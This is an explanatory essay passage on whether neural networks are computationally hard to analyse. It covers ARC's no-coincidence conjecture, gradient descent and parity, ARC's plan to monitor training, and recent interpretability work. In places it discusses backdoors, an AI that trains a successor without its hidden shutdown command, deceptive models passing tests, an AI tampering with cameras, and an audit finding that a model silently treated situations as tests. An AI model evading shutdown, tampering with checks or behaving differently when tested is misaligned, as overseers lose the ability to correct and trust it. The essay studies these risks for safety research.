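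De Bona, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, studied whether the error rate could be made smaller. Suppose *V* satisfies the conjecture, and call a circuit a mistake if it has a hit but some advice string makes *V* accept it. De Bona's method removes some of the mistakes:

1. A hit and an advice string together prove that a circuit is a mistake, so recognising mistakes is an NP problem.
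2. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete. One can therefore efficiently translate any circuit *C* into another circuit *C*′ that has a hit exactly when *C* is a mistake.
3. A stricter verifier asks for advice strings for both *C* and *C*′. If *P*(*C*) is true, *C* is not a mistake, so *C*′ has no hits and both strings exist. If *C* is a mistake, *C*′ has a hit, and *V* may reject it.

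The method also assumes *Reduction-Regularity*, which roughly means that one can choose the translation so that *V* rejects *C*′ for at least a fixed share of the mistakes. If that share is one half, ten rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.001%. Enough rounds can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired, but the verifier's running time may grow exponentially with one over the error rate.

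Hilton replied that the stronger conjecture seems plausible with that tradeoff, so even a proof that did not need the extra assumption would not make him much less confident in the original conjecture. He also saw no reason why Reduction-Regularity should be true.

The result would be more worrying for ARC if high accuracy required little computation. De Bona found that, under stronger assumptions, the running time might grow only with the logarithm of one over the error rate. A polynomial-time verifier could then have an error rate smaller than one over the number of circuits, so it would never make a mistake, and NP would equal coNP. Anyone who rejects that equality would have to give up either the conjecture or the assumptions.

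De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but notes that this should be hard to prove. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, because nobody could rule out that some circuit satisfies *P*(*C*) by chance. ARC still hopes to find a particular verifier that probably works.

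### Random neural networks

To ask the same question about neural networks, one needs random networks that behave like random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson found which activation functions make this possible. They scale the weights so that the sums in each layer have the same typical size, set the biases to zero, and follow two inputs through a very wide network. If the sums for the two inputs have correlation *k* in one layer, their correlation in the next layer is

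(*a*₀² + *a*₁²*k* + 2*a*₂²*k*² + 6*a*₃²*k*³ + …) / E[σ(*z*)²].

Here σ is the activation function, *z* is a standard Gaussian, and *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on are the coefficients in the Hermite expansion of σ. The first, *a*₀, is the average of σ(*z*). If *a*₀ isn't zero, two inputs with uncorrelated sums in one layer have correlated sums in the next.

For ReLU, *a*₀ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the average of σ(*z*)² is ½, so a correlation of 0 becomes 1/π, or about 0.32. This happens because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. Its output has a positive average, which contributes the same amount to the next layer's sums whatever the input is. Subtracting the average from every output, so that the activation function is ReLU(*z*) − 1/√(2π), removes the shared contribution:

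| Activation function | Correlation at the start | After one layer | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so the network gives nearly the same output for every input of the same length. With the shifted version, the correlation approaches 0. Tanh, an S-shaped function, also works because its positive and negative outputs balance.

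Dunbar and Aaronson's general result is that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Nonlinearity is required because a linear function that passes through zero also averages zero, but leaves the correlation unchanged from layer to layer. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth, and the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks more slowly than in reversible circuits.

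The neural version of the conjecture concerns tanh networks with random Gaussian weights and depth proportional to log *n*. In the version from Aaronson's talk, a network *C* has 2*n* binary inputs and *n* real-valued outputs. *P*(*C*) is now the property that no setting of the inputs makes all the outputs negative, an outcome that represents a catastrophe. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every network with this property when given suitable advice of polynomial length, but rejects 99% of random networks whatever advice it is given.

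If the outputs behave like independent random numbers, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making them all negative. For *n* = 10, we would again expect 1,024 catastrophes, and the chance of having none would be about *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴. This is only an estimate, because Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem covers a fixed set of inputs, not exponentially many.

Dunbar and Aaronson's paper states the conjecture with *n* inputs instead of 2*n*, which gives an average of one catastrophe per network. About 37% of random networks would have no catastrophes, so a verifier that accepted all of these could not reject 99% of random networks.

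### Could the reason be inscrutable?

ARC argues for the conjecture using the reasoning behind Gowers's principle: if a fact about a circuit is far too unlikely to be true by chance, something about the circuit should explain it. In experiments with small reversible circuits that satisfy *P*(*C*), ARC found that the reason they satisfy it was obvious from the wiring. It is unclear whether this holds for large circuits.

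Gowers limits his principle to sufficiently natural statements, and most circuits are not natural in this sense. Critics of ARC's conjecture have argued that many arbitrary mathematical facts are true without having a simpler explanation. Hilton agrees that this can happen when a fact isn't surprising enough. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle applies only when there are far more coincidences than luck would produce, so ARC chose a property that no large circuit should have by chance.

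Aaronson is sceptical. He thinks that when a network satisfies the property, it may by default do so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Dunbar and Aaronson take no side in their paper.

Cryptography can hide why a circuit satisfies *P* from anyone who reads the circuit, but it does not alone provide a counterexample. Suppose someone uses a secret 128-bit key to generate a large circuit *C* that satisfies *P*(*C*) and looks random to every efficient test. The key can serve as the advice string, because *V* can use it to regenerate the circuit and check that the result is *C*.

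More generally, *V* can accept any circuit that a sufficiently fast program can print, provided the program is at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's description. Programs this short can print fewer than 1% of all circuits, because there are so few of them. A counterexample would therefore have to be a circuit that satisfies *P*(*C*) but that nobody can compress in this way.

This also means the conjecture could be true for an unsatisfying reason, since a program that prints a circuit doesn't explain why the circuit has no hits. ARC concedes that an advice string might not describe any meaningful structure. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

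### What a refutation would mean

ARC says that a refutation might lead it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson say it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. That conclusion goes far beyond the conjecture. To refute it, one would only have to show that every verifier fails on some of the extremely rare circuits that satisfy *P*(*C*), and training might seldom or never produce such circuits.

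Interpretability researchers could also continue much of their work after a refutation. A researcher can find the parts of a network that carry out a particular task even if some other fact about the network has no explanation. ARC wants to explain everything that contributes to a network's good performance on its training data.

Even if the conjecture is true, people may be unable to use the explanations. ARC expects an advice string to be about as long as the circuit's description, which could mean billions of symbols for a network with a billion weights. It intends these explanations for algorithms such as its estimators, and does not think it safe to assume that people could understand them.

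The conjecture also gives no method for finding an advice string. A 128-bit key is short, but finding it from the circuit may be infeasible. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC hopes to avoid this problem by detecting structure when training adds it to the network.

Even with a full record of the training, a short explanation might be hard to find. Aaronson describes a question from ARC's Eric Neyman about whether one can always efficiently condense the record into a digest that is about as long as the finished model and as useful as the full record for working out the model's properties. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample in which the record is a very long number *x* and the model is *b*ˣ modulo *N*, where *N* is the product of two large primes *p* and *q*. The properties of interest are the values of *c*ˣ modulo *N* for other numbers *c*.

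The remainder when *x* is divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is a short digest of *x*. For *N* = 33 = 3 × 11, the divisor is 2 × 10 = 20, so the digest of *x* = 47 is 7, and 5⁴⁷ and 5⁷ both leave a remainder of 14 modulo 33. But finding the divisor requires knowing *p* and *q*. Aaronson sees no way to compute this digest, or any other that is short enough and works for every *c*, without factoring *N*.

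## Do the hardness results apply to networks made by ordinary training?

Nobody has proved whether networks made by ordinary training are hard or easy to analyse. The worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but training might never produce the networks on which fast methods fail. The average-case results concern other distributions, such as networks with random weights or networks that an attacker has altered.

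### Why training might avoid the hard cases

Optimists point out that nearly all the hardness proofs use networks that someone designed for the purpose, for example by writing a 3-SAT formula or a signature check into the weights. Ordinary training uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error on the training examples. Optimists argue that gradient descent is bad at learning cryptographic functions, so it is unlikely to produce such a network on its own.

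The standard illustration is parity, where the task is to say whether an odd or even number of bits are on in a secret group chosen from *n* input bits. If there are three bits and the secret group is *x*₁ and *x*₂, a network that counts all three is right on the four inputs where *x*₃ is 0 and wrong on the other four, which is no better than guessing. Every other wrong group does equally badly, however many bits there are. Getting closer to the right group therefore doesn't reduce the error, so gradient descent gets almost no guidance.

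The training signal depends only very weakly on the secret group. Suppose the right answers are +1 and −1 and the network is trained on squared error. For one weight, *g*(*x*) is the rate at which the network's output on input *x* changes with that weight. The secret group affects the rate at which the average error changes with the weight only through the average of *g*(*x*) times the right answer. Any function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities, and this average is the coefficient of the secret parity in *g*. The squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients add up to the average of *g*². If that is 1 and *n* = 100, a typical coefficient is about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. An estimate from a million examples is typically off by about 0.001, roughly a trillion times the size of the coefficient.

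Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah made an argument of this kind in 2017 and tested it by training networks on parities. When the inputs had about 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing.

Other methods learn parities easily. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which bits are in the group, so Gaussian elimination can find a group among 100 bits from about 110 examples. Gradient descent can also find small groups. There are only 161,700 groups of three among 100 bits, so each of their coefficients can be about 0.0025, which is large enough to detect with a few hundred thousand examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that a version of gradient descent can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination, if someone designs the starting weights for that purpose.

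No efficient training method can learn to predict a pseudorandom function from examples of its outputs. If one could, training a network and checking its predictions on new inputs would be an efficient way to tell the function from a random one, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

### How hard cases could still arise

These arguments apply only to learning from inputs and final answers. If the examples also show the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two bits and is easy to learn. A language model's training data can include textbooks and code that show cryptographic algorithms step by step, so the model wouldn't have to work out the algorithms from their outputs.

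A network can also be hard to analyse without computing a cryptographic function. Each neuron in the 3-SAT network only checks whether one clause is false, which is easy to learn. The difficulty comes from how the clauses overlap, and nobody knows how often training produces such overlaps. The 432-parameter network in AlgZoo came from ordinary training on a simple task, but ARC still cannot estimate its accuracy from the weights as well as it can by sampling.

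Training can produce something like a backdoor even if nobody intends it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and forgetting that carried over to new questions seemed to rely on backdoor-like mechanisms. But examining individual neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden, so the hiding was very different from cryptographic concealment.

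A malicious trainer can choose the starting weights, edit the finished ones or build a cryptographic circuit into the network, so the optimists' argument about what gradient descent finds doesn't apply to deliberate tampering. Some hardness also comes from ordinary components, since even honestly chosen random projections have colliding inputs that are infeasible to find.

A capable model might also interfere with training. Aaronson imagines that an AI with a hidden shutdown command trains a second AI with the same goals but without the command. A model that writes the code or data for its successor would have some of the freedom of a malicious trainer. This is a reason for caution about future systems, but it doesn't show that current models contain anything of the kind.

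If the optimists are right about gradient descent, the known hardness proofs do not cover networks made by ordinary training, but someone would still have to find a fast method of analysing those networks.

### Following the structure as training adds it

ARC's plan does not depend on finished networks being easy to analyse. Winer, an ARC researcher writing for himself in June 2026, accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate them. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each new structure as it appears. This would be like seeing a program's source code before the obfuscator rewrites it. The plan has four steps:

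1. Monitor the training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, together with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower this estimate.

ARC starts from a simpler scheme, in which a second AI system classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers search for inputs that make the model produce catastrophic outputs, then train it not to. This works only for failures the search can find.

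Each fact the model learns would also go into the advice. Suppose the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know this. If the model recommended the chemical, an estimator given this fact could count the recommendation as harmful. Winer thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but collecting them during training is probably possible.

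It is unclear what form the advice should take. Winer discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it, so a very short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

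He is frank about how much is missing:

| What the plan needs | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Work for some random networks; "mechanistic" has no clear definition |
| A way to detect structure and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little concrete work |
| A precise statement of what behaviour to reward | Very little recent work; the most neglected part |
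| Optional: a way to detect good results that come about for the wrong reasons | No precise conjecture; mostly on hold |

Winer writes that good toy examples of detecting structure would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The estimators have the same limitation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats problems that have random parameters but no learned ones, so they require no advice.

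ARC is willing to use samples to learn about real-world inputs, because nobody can deduce facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, possibly deceptively, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way (unless someone poisons the data).

This can even be more accurate than ordinary sampling. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 1, and we want the average of *x*². Averaging *x*² over 100 samples gives a mean squared error of 0.06. For such a curve, the average of *x*² equals the square of the mean plus 1, so we could instead estimate the mean from the samples and use this formula. That reduces the error to about 0.04.

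In December 2026, ARC gave up on one way of making "mechanistic" precise. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/*m* after *m* runs, so the sum of these errors over all *m* is infinite. ARC had conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum is finite. If that were true, AI systems could have searched for estimators with a finite sum, without needing a definition of "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved a closely related conjecture, which makes the original very likely false.

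The condition was already an imperfect substitute, because sampling at evenly spread inputs often meets it without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only slightly bad news for the matching sampling principle. They found estimators that meet the condition for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. But they now think it was a strategic mistake to spend about a person-year on a formal problem that AI would probably soon be able to solve.

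### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, explained his doubts about the plan in three posts. Hilton (2025) recommended them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who want to understand the objections. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of working at about zero, and said that people at ARC usually put it at 10–20%.

Matolcsi's main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does, and the reasons for that lie in American history. Anyone explaining the model has to accept such facts as given, but must not accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" in the same way, since a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact.

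In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher distinguished facts about the data from what the network computes from the data. Simple facts about the data may be taken from samples. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Everything the network computes from the data needs a mechanistic explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to work out, without playing any games, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent.

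Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. ARC replies that the advice now only has to describe the structure that training put into the model, rather than explain a chosen list of behaviours, and that it can be about as long as the weights. The estimator handles unstructured details by running longer on each question, though a very specific question may need extra advice.

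Another difficulty is that people often explain events by citing someone's goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and want to put it there. Suppose an AI guards a diamond. The explanation that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond fits the camera images equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the guarding. ARC agrees that its methods can't guarantee the safety of every system an aligned AI might build, but hopes the AI could use the same methods on its successors.

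The replies make the plan more specific but also more ambitious, as the ARC researcher acknowledges. They rely much more on the estimators, and ARC has not yet shown that estimators can handle trained networks of any complexity.

Someone also has to follow training from the start. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might continue training a model it already has, in which case ARC might have to ask it to start again. A person who downloads finished weights has no record of the training. Even a complete record of the training steps would not reveal the backdoor in random Fourier features, because the attacker plants it in the random numbers before the first step.

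### Is there a short digest of the training run?

A full record of training can be far larger than the model, so Neyman asked whether one can always efficiently condense it into a short, equally useful digest. In Aaronson's account of the question, the record has about *n*² bits for a model of *n* bits, and the properties of interest depend only on the finished model.

In Aaronson's possible counterexample from the previous section, the record is *x*, the model is *b*ˣ modulo *N*, and the properties are the values of *c*ˣ modulo *N*. For *N* = 33, *b* = 5 and *x* = 47, the model is 14 and the digest is 7, the remainder of 47 on division by 20. Taking *c* = 26 shows what the record and the digest add to the model:

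1. *With the record.* 26⁴⁷ leaves a remainder of 5. Repeated squaring gives this quickly, even if *x* has a million digits.
2. *With only the model.* Modulo 33, 26 is the same as 5³, so 26⁴⁷ is the same as 14³, which also leaves 5. The model therefore determines the answer, but one has to find the exponent 3 first, which seems infeasible on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large.
3. *With the digest.* 26⁷ also leaves 5. The digest works for every *c* that is a power of 5, and it is never longer than *N*.
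4. *Why the digest is hard to find.* Anyone who knows the number 20 can factor *N*. The two primes add up to 33 − 20 + 1 = 14 and multiply to 33, so they must be 3 and 11.

Aaronson has not proved that every useful digest is equally hard to find, so this is a candidate counterexample.

The hardness would not hold against a large quantum computer, which could efficiently find how often the powers of *b* repeat. The powers of 5 modulo 33, for example, repeat every ten steps, and dividing 47 by ten again leaves a remainder of 7. The computer could even recover this remainder from the model alone, without the record.

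In the comments on Aaronson's post, Geoffroy Couteau proposed a version that uses quantum-resistant encryption, where computing the short digest would mean breaking the encryption. Aaronson liked the idea but noted that someone must first encrypt a secret key and then withhold it. It is unclear what this would correspond to in machine learning, because a complete training record should show how the encrypted key was produced. In the original example, by contrast, one can pick a suitable *N* without anyone ever knowing its factors.

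Both examples suggest that even ARC's approach has hard worst cases, and that it may have to build its advice step by step during training, using regularities the examples lack. But both are contrived, so neither shows that ordinary training lacks a useful digest.

### What interpretability teams have found

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

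*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the translation. One copy of the language model learns to describe in words a list of numbers from inside the model, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods.

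This success is consistent with the hardness theorems. The method describes what happens inside the model when it runs on a chosen input, and any network can be run efficiently. It does not search for the input that would trigger a hidden behaviour.

The difficulty of a complete account shows how far certain people got with certain tools in a few years, which isn't evidence of computational hardness either. Lindsey also gives urgency as a reason for the change, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning and their developers need to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred. A team might drop a feasible project for such reasons.

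Better methods have made some parts of the problem easier. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons add to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

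In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the apparent disorder inside neural networks came from weak tools and flaws in early architectures. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata presents the essay's broader claim as a working hypothesis.

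Some questions about a network can be hard to answer even when every neuron is readable, as in the 3-SAT network. To learn whether trained networks are computationally hard to analyse, researchers would have to measure how the computation needed to answer a fixed question grows with network size. Even a steep increase would show only that the methods they tried scale badly, because a faster method might still exist.
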